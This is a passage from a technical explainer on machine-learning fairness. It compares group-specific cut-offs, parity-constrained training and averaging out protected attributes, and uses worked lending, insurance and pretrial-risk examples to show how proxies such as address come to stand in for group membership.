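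The benchmark measures only accuracy and gaps in error rates, not dependence on proxies, so a model that relied heavily on address could rank first if its predictions were accurate. It also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data and left images and text to later work; scores on those may be further from the best possible. They did not find Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples in any of their datasets, and suggest that gradient boosting comes close to the best possible score on tabular data.

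### Later tests of group cut-offs

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a widely used implementation of group cut-offs from the software toolkit Fairlearn. The tests paired models with eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education, for 21 combinations in total. Narla did not compare cut-offs with in-model methods, so the study does not replicate Cruz and Hardt, but it shows how cut-offs can fail in ordinary use.

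Cut-offs for demographic parity reduced the gap in favourable predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 0.05. Most of the failures with large gaps came from how Narla measured the gap. Narla compared the highest and lowest group rates, however small the group, and the test data for predicting reoffending contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the cut-offs reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

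The remaining failure came from fitting the cut-offs to the model's training records. A random forest that predicted students' results fitted its training records perfectly, so its scores on them were misleading. Cut-offs fitted to those scores increased the gap on new data from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla fitted the cut-offs to records not used to train the forest, the gap fell to 0.007. Cruz and Hardt had used separate validation data.

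Narla also analysed the same law-school data with and without race as an input. With gradient boosting, removing race barely changed the gap in predicted bar passage, from 0.351 to 0.342. Group cut-offs lowered the gap to 0.030 with race and 0.014 without it. Demographic parity was almost as easy to reach in the model without race, but this doesn't show how much of that model's gap came from proxies.

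Some of the reported loss of accuracy from cut-offs occurs because the developer is optimizing a different measure. Narla's software chose cut-offs to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, while the original models used a standard cut-off. In one lending dataset, the new cut-offs brought income groups close to parity by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, although only 20% had defaulted. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) measured the same effect. Post-processing reduced accuracy in the worst-served subgroup by 13.3 percentage points, but balanced accuracy by only 3.2.

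### When the order within a group is right

Group cut-offs can be enough even if a lender's score isn't the best possible, because the decisions they can produce depend only on how the score orders applicants within each group. Goethals and colleagues suppose that each person has a fair chance p(x, a) of the favourable outcome, and that the lender has a score S(x, a) that reproduces biased data perfectly. The best fair decisions approve everyone whose p exceeds some cut-off. They show that group cut-offs on S can reproduce all of these decisions if and only if, for almost every pair of people in the same group, the one with the higher p doesn't have the lower S.

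The bank's group-blind score shows why the condition is necessary. In group 0, it ranks people with poor records and favoured addresses above people with good records who live elsewhere. A fair rule that requires a 35% chance of repaying approves only the people with good records, which no cut-off on the score can do. The condition is also sufficient, because if the score keeps the fair order within each group, every cut-off on p has a matching cut-off on S in that group.

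Goethals and colleagues conclude that changing the order within a group makes sense only if the original order was biased. If that order was right, they see no practical reason to use anything but group cut-offs, unless the law forbids them or the lender doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to.

They then measured how much four in-model methods change the order. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets, applied each method with its default settings and compared the new scores with the original ones using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. Each cell gives tau within the protected group, then within the other group.

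| Dataset | Learning fair representations | Disparate impact remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.64, 0.66 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.15, 0.53 | 0.88, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.94 |
| Dutch occupations | −0.01, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.81, 0.91 | 0.85, 0.79 |
| Law school | 0.62, 0.52 | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.90, 0.91 | −0.87, −0.74 |
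| Student performance | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.73, 0.68 | 0.84, 0.79 |

All four methods changed the order within groups on every dataset. Learning fair representations, which replaces each person's features with a version meant to contain less information about the group, left the rankings in the income and occupation data essentially random. The meta fair classifier nearly reversed the ranking of law students. Group cut-offs don't change the scores, so they would keep the order within each group the same, with a tau of 1 on every dataset.

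Some of the reordering improved the predictions. On the income data, adversarial debiasing, which penalizes a model when a second model can guess the group from its output, raised the AUC from 0.811 to 0.834 for women and from 0.826 to 0.843 for men. On the student data, the same method lowered the AUC from 0.819 to 0.757 in the protected group and from 0.788 to 0.779 in the other. Goethals and colleagues did not tune the methods, so the experiment provides little evidence about which is best. If there is no reason to think the ranking within groups is biased, they recommend in-model debiasing only where it improves that ranking.

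The AUC is a useful check only if the recorded outcomes are correct. If they are biased, a method that restores the fair order can appear to make the ranking worse.

### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Label bias can defeat group cut-offs even when the lender has the best score its data allow. Suppose the true chances of repaying in the lending example stay the same, but the bank's records raise the repayment rate by 0.2 for everyone with a favoured address, in both groups. Perhaps its branches there give late payers more time and never record their defaults. The group-aware model then learns

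0.3 + 0.1·L + 0.4·A + 0.2·N

| Record | Neighbourhood | Group 0: true chance | Group 0: score | Group 1: true chance | Group 1: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Favoured | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Poor | Favoured | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Good | Other | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Poor | Other | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Within each group, everyone with a favoured address now ranks above everyone without one. The group-blind score gave the same order, so if the bank makes 50 loans per group, it approves the same kinds of applicants as before. In group 1, it again refuses all 12 people with good records who live outside the favoured neighbourhood.

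This time the model uses the address because the records favour some addresses, not as a proxy for group, which is already an input. On average, this error in the records adds 0.16 to group 1's scores and 0.04 to group 0's. Group cut-offs can remove that difference of 0.12, but within each group people with favoured addresses keep their advantage of 0.2. An error below 0.1 would not have reversed the order, and neither would a small enough proxy effect.

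None of the bank's usual checks would reveal the problem. According to the records, the score is perfectly calibrated within groups. The bank's 100 loans would produce 72.6 recorded repayments on average, compared with 69 if it ranked each group by payment record. A benchmark that used these records would therefore rate the rule that favours the address higher, even though ranking by payment record would produce slightly more actual repayments. The optimality theorem still holds, but only for recorded repayment, and the bank cares about actual repayment.

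Group cut-offs can correct for an error that depends only on the group. If the records overstated the repayment rate by the same amount for everyone in group 1, the ranking within each group would still be right, and demographic parity would select the right people. Equal opportunity and equalized odds would still depend on the incorrect records.

### Equally fair rules that choose different people

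Even with accurate records, a fairness requirement rarely determines who gets a loan. In the original lending example, group cut-offs on the group-blind score and on the group-aware score can both approve 50 people in each group, but on average 20 of the 100 borrowers differ between the two, 10 in each group. The bank would see almost no difference in approval rates or repayments between a rule that depends on the address and one that ignores it.

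Goethals and colleagues connect this to research on predictive multiplicity, which studies models that perform about equally well but make different decisions about individuals. In their Dutch data, for example, adversarial debiasing changed the AUC among women only from 0.884 to 0.881 but reversed the order of roughly one pair of women in ten (tau = 0.81). A woman could therefore lose her place to another even though the model predicts about as well as before.

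Post-processing can be arbitrary too. When a correction for equalized odds reverses decisions at random, a new run can reverse different people's decisions. Narla found that otherwise identical runs of the Fairlearn software gave different results until he fixed the random seed used to choose between cut-offs. Fixing the seed makes the results reproducible, but whether some applicants get a loan still depends on chance.

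Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue for removing the random variation that makes models differ. That would help with lotteries and unstable training, but neither affects how the model in the lending example uses neighbourhood. Given enough data, every run of the group-blind model would rank the same applicants by address.

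## Training under a parity constraint, and how it can increase reliance on proxies

A bank that wants a different ranking has to train a different model. One common approach is parity-constrained training, which penalizes or limits differences between groups while fitting the model. The developer needs to know each person's group in the training data, but the finished model can work without it. This appeals to lenders that aren't allowed to use race or sex in their decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is legal.

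### How the constraint enters training

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, limit the covariance between the group and the score. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features, θᵀx, into a probability, and the training problem becomes

minimize −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) subject to |(1/n) · Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā) · θᵀxᵢ| ≤ c

The first part is the usual fit to the data, Ā is the average of A, and c is the covariance the developer allows. With two groups, zero covariance means θᵀx has the same average in both. Constraining approval rates directly is harder, because a rate doesn't change until someone crosses the cut-off. The covariance constraint keeps the problem convex, so standard software can find the best solution.

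In the lending example, zero covariance requires 0.2·θ_L + 0.6·θ_N = 0, where 0.2 and 0.6 are the differences between the groups' shares of people with good payment records and with favoured addresses. Neighbourhood's weight is then minus one third of the payment record's, as it was when the bank retrained its linear model for equal average scores. The fitted model gives people with good records 0.58 if they live in the favoured neighbourhood and 0.61 if they live elsewhere. People with poor records get 0.49 and 0.52, respectively.

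Equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates. At the bank's cut-off of 0.55, the model approves everyone with a good record and nobody else, so approval rates are 40% in group 0 and 60% in group 1. At a cut-off of 0.5, it refuses only people who have both a poor record and a favoured address, and the rates are 88% and 68%.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, constrain the rates themselves. They attach a price λₖ to each constraint and solve

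min over Q, max over λ ≥ 0 of: err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ · (gapₖ(Q) − εₖ)

Here Q is a random mixture of classifiers, err is its error rate, gapₖ is a difference between one group's approval rate and the overall rate, and εₖ is the largest difference allowed. Once the prices are fixed, the problem is ordinary training with its own costs for each person. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1. For demographic parity, approving person i costs

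1{Yᵢ = 0} + λ_{Aᵢ}/p_{Aᵢ} − Σₐ λₐ

where pₐ is group a's share of the data. Each λₐ is the price for approving too many of group a minus the price for approving too few, so it can be negative. The last two terms add a surcharge for approving members of the group with the higher approval rate and give a discount for the other group. The algorithm trains a classifier, measures the gaps, raises the prices of the violated constraints and trains again. For equalized odds, the surcharge also depends on whether the person repaid.

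A third method is adversarial debiasing, in which a second model, the adversary, guesses the group from the predictor's output, as in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018). (Other methods set an adversary on a model's internal representation.) Write L_P for the prediction loss, L_A for the adversary's loss and W for the predictor's weights. Each training step moves W against the direction

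∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α·∇L_A

The first term in the predictor's update improves its predictions. The second removes any part of that step that would change the adversary's loss, and the third makes the adversary's guesses worse. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the predictions must not reveal more about group membership than the outcome does. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor meets the requirement if training converges and the adversary guesses no better with the predictor's output than without it. They acknowledge that most neural networks don't meet the assumptions behind their convergence argument. On census data, their model came within about 1% of equalized odds.

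### Why proxies lower the cost of parity

Agarwal and colleagues' surcharge depends on the group, but a group-blind model sees only the features. The average surcharge for people with the same features therefore depends on q, the probability that one of them belongs to group 1. If the groups are equally large and the surcharge is s for group 1 and −s for group 0, the average is s·(2q − 1). With the bank's costs, the cheapest rule is

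approve if R ≥ 0.55 + s·(2q − 1)

This is the personal cut-off that Xian and Zhao's method applies after training.

In the lending example, training for full demographic parity can produce a mix of two classifiers that gives each applicant the same chance of a loan as that method did. For a random three quarters of applicants, the bank lends to those with good payment records. For the other quarter, it lends to those who live outside the favoured neighbourhood, whatever their records. The bank still relies less on neighbourhood than it did under its original rule, which decided every application by address.

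The constraint can also introduce reliance on a proxy where there was none. Suppose the group has no effect on repayment, so the true chance of repaying is 0.5 + 0.1·L. An unconstrained model ignores neighbourhood and approves the 100 people with good records, but 40 are from group 0 and 60 from group 1, which violates demographic parity. Training for parity leads to the same mixture as before, so a favoured address now lowers an applicant's chance of a loan by 25 percentage points. The bank can expect 58.6 repayments from 100 loans instead of 60. With group cut-offs and a lottery for ties, it could make 50 loans in each group without using neighbourhood and expect 59 repayments.

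A group-blind model trained for demographic parity can need strong proxies for group membership to reach parity without losing much accuracy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* points out that policymakers may expect developers to find and remove these same variables.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove the general result for two groups and squared error. Under mild conditions, the best group-blind prediction that satisfies demographic parity depends on the features only through the unconstrained prediction E[Y | X] and

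Δ(x) = P(A = 1 | x)/P(A = 1) − P(A = 0 | x)/P(A = 0)

which is the measure of group resemblance in Chen and colleagues' bias score, with the sign reversed. Two people with the same chance of repaying can therefore get different predictions because one of them looks more like a member of group 1.

They also prove that any group-blind prediction satisfying demographic parity must tie or reverse some pairs of people that the unconstrained prediction ranks within a group. This holds whenever the unconstrained prediction violates parity and the features never reveal anyone's group with certainty. Suppose the new prediction kept the order in both groups. The unconstrained prediction would then be a function of the new one, and the same function in both groups because every set of features occurs in both. Since the new prediction has the same distribution in each group, the unconstrained one would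 too, which contradicts the assumption that it violates parity.

Some reversals make a ranking more accurate, and the covariance constraint happened to correct most of the errors in the bank's original ranking. In the version where the group has no effect on repayment, the original ranking had no errors, so any reversal makes it worse.

Relaxing the parity requirement doesn't remove the dependence on Δ. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) minimize squared error plus λ times a measure of the remaining disparity. Their solution pairs people whose features point to different groups. If the penalty is the squared Wasserstein distance, which grows with the distance between the two groups' predictions, each pair's predictions move towards each other in proportion to each person's |Δ|. The prediction therefore moves further for the person whose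 features indicate their group more clearly. A total variation penalty depends only on whether predictions match, so it merges the pairs of predictions that can be merged with little added squared error and leaves the others unchanged.

Generali Lince and colleagues compute these predictions after training, but their theorem describes the best predictor regardless of how a developer obtains it. In their experiments on law students' grades and local crime rates, the Wasserstein version usually gave the better trade-off, even when they measured disparity by total variation. Guessing each person's group and then applying that group's correction worked worse than using the probabilities directly.

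The problem disappears if the features completely determine the group. It also disappears if the features have the same distribution in both groups, because every group-blind rule then satisfies demographic parity. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) describes both cases as unrealistic.

### Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley's comparison with group cut-offs

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley compare group cut-offs with disparate learning processes, which are methods that use group membership in training but not at decision time.

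Their theorem uses p(x, a), the true chance of a favourable outcome given the features x and the group a. If a group-blind rule and the best group-aware rule approve the same share of each group, the group-blind rule is less accurate unless the two rules make the same decisions. The proof compares the people on whom the rules disagree. The best rule approves the members of each group with the highest p, so whenever the group-blind rule approves someone else, it rejects a person in the same group with a higher chance, which reduces accuracy. The theorem also covers looser limits on the difference or ratio between approval rates.

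Lipton and colleagues point out that a flexible group-blind model can avoid this loss if the features determine the group. This gives developers a reason to add features that predict the group but not the outcome.

They illustrated the opposite situation, where the features only partly reveal the group, with a simulated employer that had hired on work experience alone. Women averaged 5 years' experience and men 11, and people with more than about 10 years were more likely than not to be hired. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. (The paper's formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, which must be a mistake, because the text and figure give it to women.) The data covered 2,000 people, 30% of whom were held back for testing.

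Lipton and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier to make hiring decisions. It used experience and was 96% accurate, but its selection ratio, the women's hiring rate divided by the men's, was 26%. They then trained a second model with code released by Zafar and colleagues. The selection ratio rose to 105%, but accuracy fell to 74%, and the model favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough. Separate cut-offs for men and women would have hired the most experienced people of each sex.

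The second study used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing the labels of 25% of the admitted women to rejections. Sex was hard to predict from the features, and a model trained to do so had an AUC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

On the half of the data held back for testing, the constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of those 43 applicants were women, all with features more typical of male applicants. The selection ratio rose from 71.4% to 77.6%, the highest the method could reach. At the same accuracy, group cut-offs did only slightly better, reaching 78.3%. Their main advantage was that they could raise the ratio to nearly 100% if accuracy was allowed to fall by up to one percentage point.

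Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The last column gives the selection ratio that separate cut-offs for each group achieved with the same accuracy as the constrained model.

| Data | Protected attribute | Unconstrained: accuracy | Unconstrained: selection ratio | Constrained: accuracy | Constrained: selection ratio | Group cut-offs: selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
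| Census income | Sex | 0.85 | 31% | 0.85 | 29% | 52.9% |
| Bank marketing | Marital status | 0.89 | 82% | 0.89 | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit default | Sex | 0.82 | 88% | 0.74 | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee attrition | Marital status | 0.87 | 65% | 0.86 | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer attrition | Marital status | 0.80 | 49% | 0.79 | 84% | 100.2% |

Some of these results reflect a poor fit more than a trade-off between parity and accuracy. On the credit data, the constrained model lost 8 percentage points of accuracy and ended up further from parity. On the income data, the constraint achieved nothing, although Zafar and colleagues report reaching equal rates in training on a larger extract of the same census. Lipton and colleagues note that the method is an approximation and say they were not trying to beat it. Their theorem doesn't depend on these experiments, but it assumes that the lender knows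 the true probabilities.

### Networks that come to encode the group

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, looked for the same behaviour inside neural networks. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling", "young" and "male". They trained networks to predict one attribute under demographic parity for another, by adding λ times this penalty to the training loss:

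(average of σ(f(x)) in group 1 − average of σ(f(x)) in group 0)²

where σ(f(x)) is the predicted probability. To find out how much the network knew about the group, they froze it and trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from its last layer.

The experiments covered 72 pairs of attributes, with 12 values of the penalty weight λ for each. In 71 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. For networks that predicted whether a person was labelled attractive, with sex as the protected attribute, the accuracy of recovering sex rose by more than 8 percentage points to 98%.

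A network can contain information without using it, so Lohaus and colleagues also built a model whose use of the group was explicit. It had two outputs, f for the target and g for the protected attribute, which they combined as

F(x) = f(x) + a₁·g(x) + a₂

With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, this model matched the decisions of a parity-trained network about as closely as did a second network trained in the same way from a different random start. For the networks closest to parity in the attractiveness task, replacing each person's g with the median value for the other group changed about 30% of decisions, compared with roughly 7% from retraining the network. Few decisions changed for smiling, where the penalty had reduced the gap only from about 15 to 10 percentage points.

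The replacement test shows how the two-output model behaves, so its evidence about the original network is strong but indirect. Photographs reveal sex almost completely, so these networks are close to the case in which the features determine the group. Lohaus and colleagues found similar behaviour when they changed training labels to equalize the groups, a method from Kamiran and Calders. They do not claim that every parity method works this way, and they did not test methods designed to remove the group from the internal representation.

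Some newer methods infer the group explicitly. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains one model to sort people into groups and a separate classifier for each inferred group. It also bounds how much worse the result can be than with the true groups. The bound depends on how much the data in the inferred groups differ from those in the true groups. A lender using this method could at least see which features put an applicant in a group.

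### When a constraint helps

Zafar and colleagues defend demographic parity for cases where past decisions were biased and nobody knows the correct outcomes. Accuracy measured against those decisions is then a poor guide. Where the correct outcomes are available, they suggest comparing error rates instead.

A parity constraint helps in the label-bias example from the previous section, where the bank's records overstated repayment by 0.2 for everyone with a favoured address and group cut-offs could not correct the resulting order. If the score must have zero covariance with group, neighbourhood's weight must be minus one third of the payment record's, whatever repayment rates the records show. A group-blind linear model therefore ranks everyone with a good record above everyone with a poor one, and a bank making 100 loans would lend to exactly the 100 people with good records. The constraint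 corrects this error because the favoured addresses are more common in group 1. An error attached to a feature that is equally common in both groups would remain in the score.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds would still rely on the faulty records. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) stresses that training has to account for errors that are more common in one group than another. It also warns that "correcting" accurate labels can increase inequality.

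When outcomes are recorded accurately, these two requirements give a model less reason to use proxies than demographic parity does, because a perfect predictor satisfies them. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) notes this about equal opportunity. The bank's predictions, however, are far from perfect. In the original example, approving people by payment record alone would give true positive rates of 47% in group 0 and 63% in group 1. A group-blind model trained to close that gap would again favour addresses more common in group 0. Lipton and colleagues say that their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity.

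Constrained training can also help when the developer must use a simple kind of model. The theorem in favour of group cut-offs assumes the best possible score, and Woodworth and colleagues give examples where cut-offs perform poorly on a restricted one. Agarwal and colleagues guarantee that, given enough data, their mixture of permitted classifiers has close to the lowest error of any such mixture that meets the constraint. On four datasets, their method generally matched or beat post-processing. In a later and larger benchmark, however, Cruz and Hardt found no method that beat group cut-offs on the best available score. Agarwal and colleagues also gave every method the protected attribute as an input, so their experiments don't show how a group-blind model would have performed.

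If a model can take group membership as an input, it can reach parity without relying on a proxy. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small artificial dataset in which the protected attribute r is 0 or 1 and a second input u is on average one unit higher when r = 1. An ordinary logistic regression learned σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ converts the sum to a probability. With the adversary, it learned σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The negative weight on r cancels the average difference in u between the groups, much as separate cut-offs for each group would. If u had been the only input, the logistic regression could have kept its predictions from revealing r only by ignoring u.

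A developer can also protect particular people from the constraint. Zafar and colleagues minimize the covariance while requiring that the loss for these people be no higher than under the unconstrained model. Protecting the women whom the simulated employer would have hired would prevent the model from rejecting them for short hair, at least in the training data, but long-haired men could still gain. In their experiments, the protected version was less accurate at the same selection ratio because it reached parity by accepting more people from both groups.

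Another option is to adjust the features before applying the penalty. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) do this for data with no record of the group. They estimate group membership with a mixture model, which looks for clusters in variables likely to reflect the group. They then regress every feature on the estimated group probabilities and train on the residuals, with a further penalty if the predictions still follow those probabilities. If the adjusted features have the same average in every group, any set of weights satisfies a covariance constraint, so the constraint no longer pushes neighbourhood's weight below zero. Lin and Booth report much smaller group disparities with a modest loss of accuracy, including on census and reoffending data. The method depends on the clusters matching the protected groups, which a lender with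 no record of race or sex cannot check.

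## Taking the proxy's contribution out of the model

A parity constraint changes the weight on neighbourhood by whatever amount brings the groups closer together, which may be more or less than the proxy effect. Pope and Sydnor's method targets the proxy effect itself. The developer includes the protected attribute when fitting the model, then averages it out before scoring anyone.

### Fitting with the group, then averaging it out

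The developer first fits a group-aware model, E[Y | X, A]. To score a person with features x, the developer works out what the model would predict for that person as a member of each group, then averages these predictions using each group's share of the population:

h(x) = Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] · P(A = a)

The group-blind score is the same sum weighted by P(A = a | X = x). In h(x), the weights are the same for everyone, so the features can't affect the score by predicting a person's group.

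With two groups, the amount removed is

E[Y | x] − h(x) = [P(A = 1 | x) − P(A = 1)] · (E[Y | x, A = 1] − E[Y | x, A = 0])

The two factors correspond to the two conditions for proxy dependence: the features must shift the guess about the group, and the group must matter for the prediction. If either factor is zero, the score does not change.

What remains is clearest from comparing two people with features x and x′:

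h(x) − h(x′) = Σₐ P(A = a) · (E[Y | x, a] − E[Y | x′, a])

Each term compares two members of the same group, so a feature keeps its weight only to the extent that it helps predict the outcome within groups. It loses any weight that came from distinguishing one group from another.

In a linear regression, this means using the coefficients from a version that includes group membership. Yang and Dobbie illustrate it in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) with 100 imaginary defendants, half of them Black and half white. The model predicts who will miss a court date, and 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white ones have a criminal record. Without race in the regression, a record raises the predicted risk by 70.7 percentage points. With race included, it raises the risk by 54.1 points, so the other 16.6 came from the link between records and race. Yang and Dobbie then enter the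 average value of race, 0.5, for everyone. The gap between the groups' average predicted risks is then 27 points, compared with 35 when race is left out and 60 when the model uses each person's race.

Entering the average group value and averaging the predictions give the same result in a linear model, but not in a logistic one. Suppose a logistic model predicts 50% for someone as a member of one group and 98% as a member of the other. The average prediction is 74%, but entering a group value of 0.5 gives 87.5%. If group membership only adds a constant to the log-odds, both methods rank people in the same order, so the choice matters more for setting prices than for choosing whom to accept.

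### The lending example after the correction

For the bank, whose groups are equally large, the averaged score is the one that CAFP reached by flipping the recorded attribute:

h = 0.5 + 0.1·L

Neighbourhood drops out, and the payment record keeps only its real contribution of 0.1.

At the cut-off of 0.55, the bank now approves everyone with a good record, 40 people in group 0 and 60 in group 1. Compared with the original rule, 44 people with poor records and favoured addresses lose their loans, and 44 people with good records who live elsewhere gain them. The gap in approval rates falls from 60 percentage points to 20, which is the difference between the groups' shares of good payment records. The true positive rates are 47% in group 0 and 63% in group 1, and the false positive rates are 36% and 50%.

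If the bank also wants demographic parity, it can set a separate cut-off for each group on the new score. The new score ranks the members of each group in the same order as the group-aware score, so group cut-offs on either score lead to the same decisions. The bank lends to 50 people in each group without using neighbourhood.

| Score | Cut-off | Loans in group 0 | Loans in group 1 | Expected repayments | Address affects decisions |
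|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 0.55 for everyone | 20 | 80 | 67.6 | Yes |
| Group-blind | By group | 50 | 50 | 58.6 | Yes |
| Averaged | 0.55 for everyone | 40 | 60 | 64.0 | No |
| Averaged | By group | 50 | 50 | 59.0 | No |

When the bank removes the proxy effect by switching from the group-blind score to the averaged one, it gets 3.6 fewer repayments per 100 loans, although the averaged score ranks the members of each group more accurately. Repayments fall because group membership predicts repayment in this example, and the group-blind score partly captured that through the address. If the bank instead requires 50 loans in each group, guessing the group from the address no longer helps, and the averaged score does slightly better than the group-blind one.

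Averaging makes calibration within groups worse. The averaged scores add up to 54 expected repayments in group 0, where the true figure is 34, and to 56 in group 1, where it is 76. That is an error of 20 in each group, up from about 12.5 with the group-blind score. This is unavoidable when group membership matters for repayment and the score is not allowed to reflect it, even indirectly.

A bank that can set a different cut-off for each group gains nothing here from averaging, because it could apply those cut-offs to the group-aware score instead. Averaging helps a bank that has group records for fitting the model but can't use an applicant's group when deciding.

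### Dropping the feature instead

If the bank deletes neighbourhood and refits the group-blind model, people with good records score 0.64 and people with poor ones 0.46. A good record now adds 0.18 to the score, of which 0.08 is proxy dependence, up from 0.052. Without neighbourhood, the model relies more on the record as a stand-in for the group. At a cut-off of 0.55 the decisions are the same as with the averaged score, but a bank that used the scores to set interest rates would charge people too much for a poor record.

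Deleting a feature also discards its legitimate contribution. Suppose a favoured address really raised the chance of repaying by 0.15. The group-blind model would give it a weight of 0.384, which is 0.15 plus the same 0.234 of proxy dependence. Averaging would keep the 0.15 that deletion discards.

Deleting a proxy feature sometimes increases the disparity. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which two features together reveal the group. Removing one and retraining the model raised the paper's measure of disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%.

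Deletion is nevertheless common. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight risk tools used in American criminal justice. All eight leave out race, and three also leave out some of its correlates. The US Parole Commission, for example, dropped employment and education from its score because they were heavily correlated with race, but kept criminal history, which is also usually correlated with race. In the New York data that Yang and Dobbie analyse, each of the 11 inputs was associated with race in at least one regression, so a strict rule against correlated inputs would have excluded all of them.

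Pope and Sydnor tried their method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states use to find unemployed people who are likely to exhaust their benefits. They report that it can eliminate proxy effects while preserving more accuracy than restricting the contentious variables outright. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission took a similar approach, according to a report that Yang and Dobbie cite. It controlled for race and county when it estimated the weights for a proposed risk scale, then left both out of the scale.

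### Insurance prices and the three group criteria

Lindholm and colleagues call the insurance version of this method discrimination-free insurance pricing. The insurer models the expected claim using all the information, including the protected attribute, and then averages the predictions over that attribute's values, using the same weights for every policyholder.

Their example of a portfolio without proxy inference also shows whether such a price meets the usual group criteria. The portfolio has two independent rating variables, X₁ and X₂, and a protected attribute D, each with a standard normal distribution. The correlation with D is 0.1 for X₁ and 0.9 for X₂. Given all three, the claim Y is normally distributed with mean X₁ and variance 1 + X₂². The discrimination-free, group-aware and group-blind prices are therefore all equal to X₁.

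This price violates demographic parity and equalized odds because X₁ is correlated with D. It also violates predictive parity, which here requires people who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims, whatever their D. Among people with a price of 0, the variance of claims is about 1.2 when D = 0 and 4.5 when D = 2, because X₂ makes claims more variable and is closely related to D.

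This last failure is milder than it looks because only the spread of claims differs between groups. People who pay the same price have the same average claim at every value of D, so the price is correct on average for each group. With a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, the average determines the whole distribution, so a score of this kind would satisfy the criterion. The violations of demographic parity and equalized odds would remain, because they don't depend on the spread.

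Lindholm and colleagues object to demographic parity because the correlation between X₁ and D depends on who an insurer's customers are. A competitor whose customers show no such correlation could keep using X₁. Their further claim that the first insurer could charge only a flat average price isn't quite right, because the price X₁ − X₂/9 is uncorrelated with D and, since all the variables are jointly normal, independent of it. This price has a correlation of 0.99 with the original. But the insurer would be charging people according to X₂, which has no bearing on their expected claims, only because X₂ reveals the protected attribute. Demographic parity would have created proxy dependence in a price that had none, as parity-constrained training did in the lending example when the group had no effect on repayment.

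Lindholm and colleagues leave some commercial problems open, including adverse selection, in which overcharged customers leave and undercharged ones stay. If the bank priced loans using the averaged score, everyone with a good record would pay the same rate, although 80% of those in group 1 repay and only 40% of those in group 0 do. A competitor that priced by address could attract many of the bank's best customers.

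Averaging can also make the predicted total wrong. Suppose a good record raised the chance of repaying by 0.1 in group 0 but by 0.3 in group 1, so that the true chances were 0.3 + 0.1·L and 0.5 + 0.3·L. The averaged score would be 0.4 + 0.2·L, which predicts 100 repayments from the 200 applicants. The true number is 102, because good records are more common in the group where they raise the chance of repaying more. An insurer that underestimated its total claims in this way would have to rescale its premiums to cover them.

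### Two algorithms in New York's pretrial data

Yang and Dobbie tested the averaging method, which they call the colorblinding-inputs algorithm, on 264,379 New York City criminal cases that began between 2008 and 2013. The defendants were Black and white men released before trial, and 76% were Black. The outcome was a missed court date, which occurred in 16% of the Black defendants' cases and 10% of the white defendants'.

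They compared it with a second method, the minorities-as-whites algorithm, which fits the model to white defendants only and then applies it to everyone. It predicts E[Y | x, A = white] for every defendant, which amounts to giving one group a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. Either choice of group weights removes the proxy effect because the weights don't depend on the person's features, but the choice does change the level of the scores. In the lending example, using group 0's model for everyone gives 0.3 + 0.1·L and using group 1's gives 0.7 + 0.1·L. Both rank applicants in the same order, but at a cut-off of 0.55 the first rejects everyone and the second approves everyone, so the bank would need a new cut-off.

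The table gives the percentage of released defendants who would be Black if judges released the lowest-risk 50%, 70% or 90% of the sample under each model.

| Share released | Race as an input | Race left out | Averaged over race | Fitted to white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
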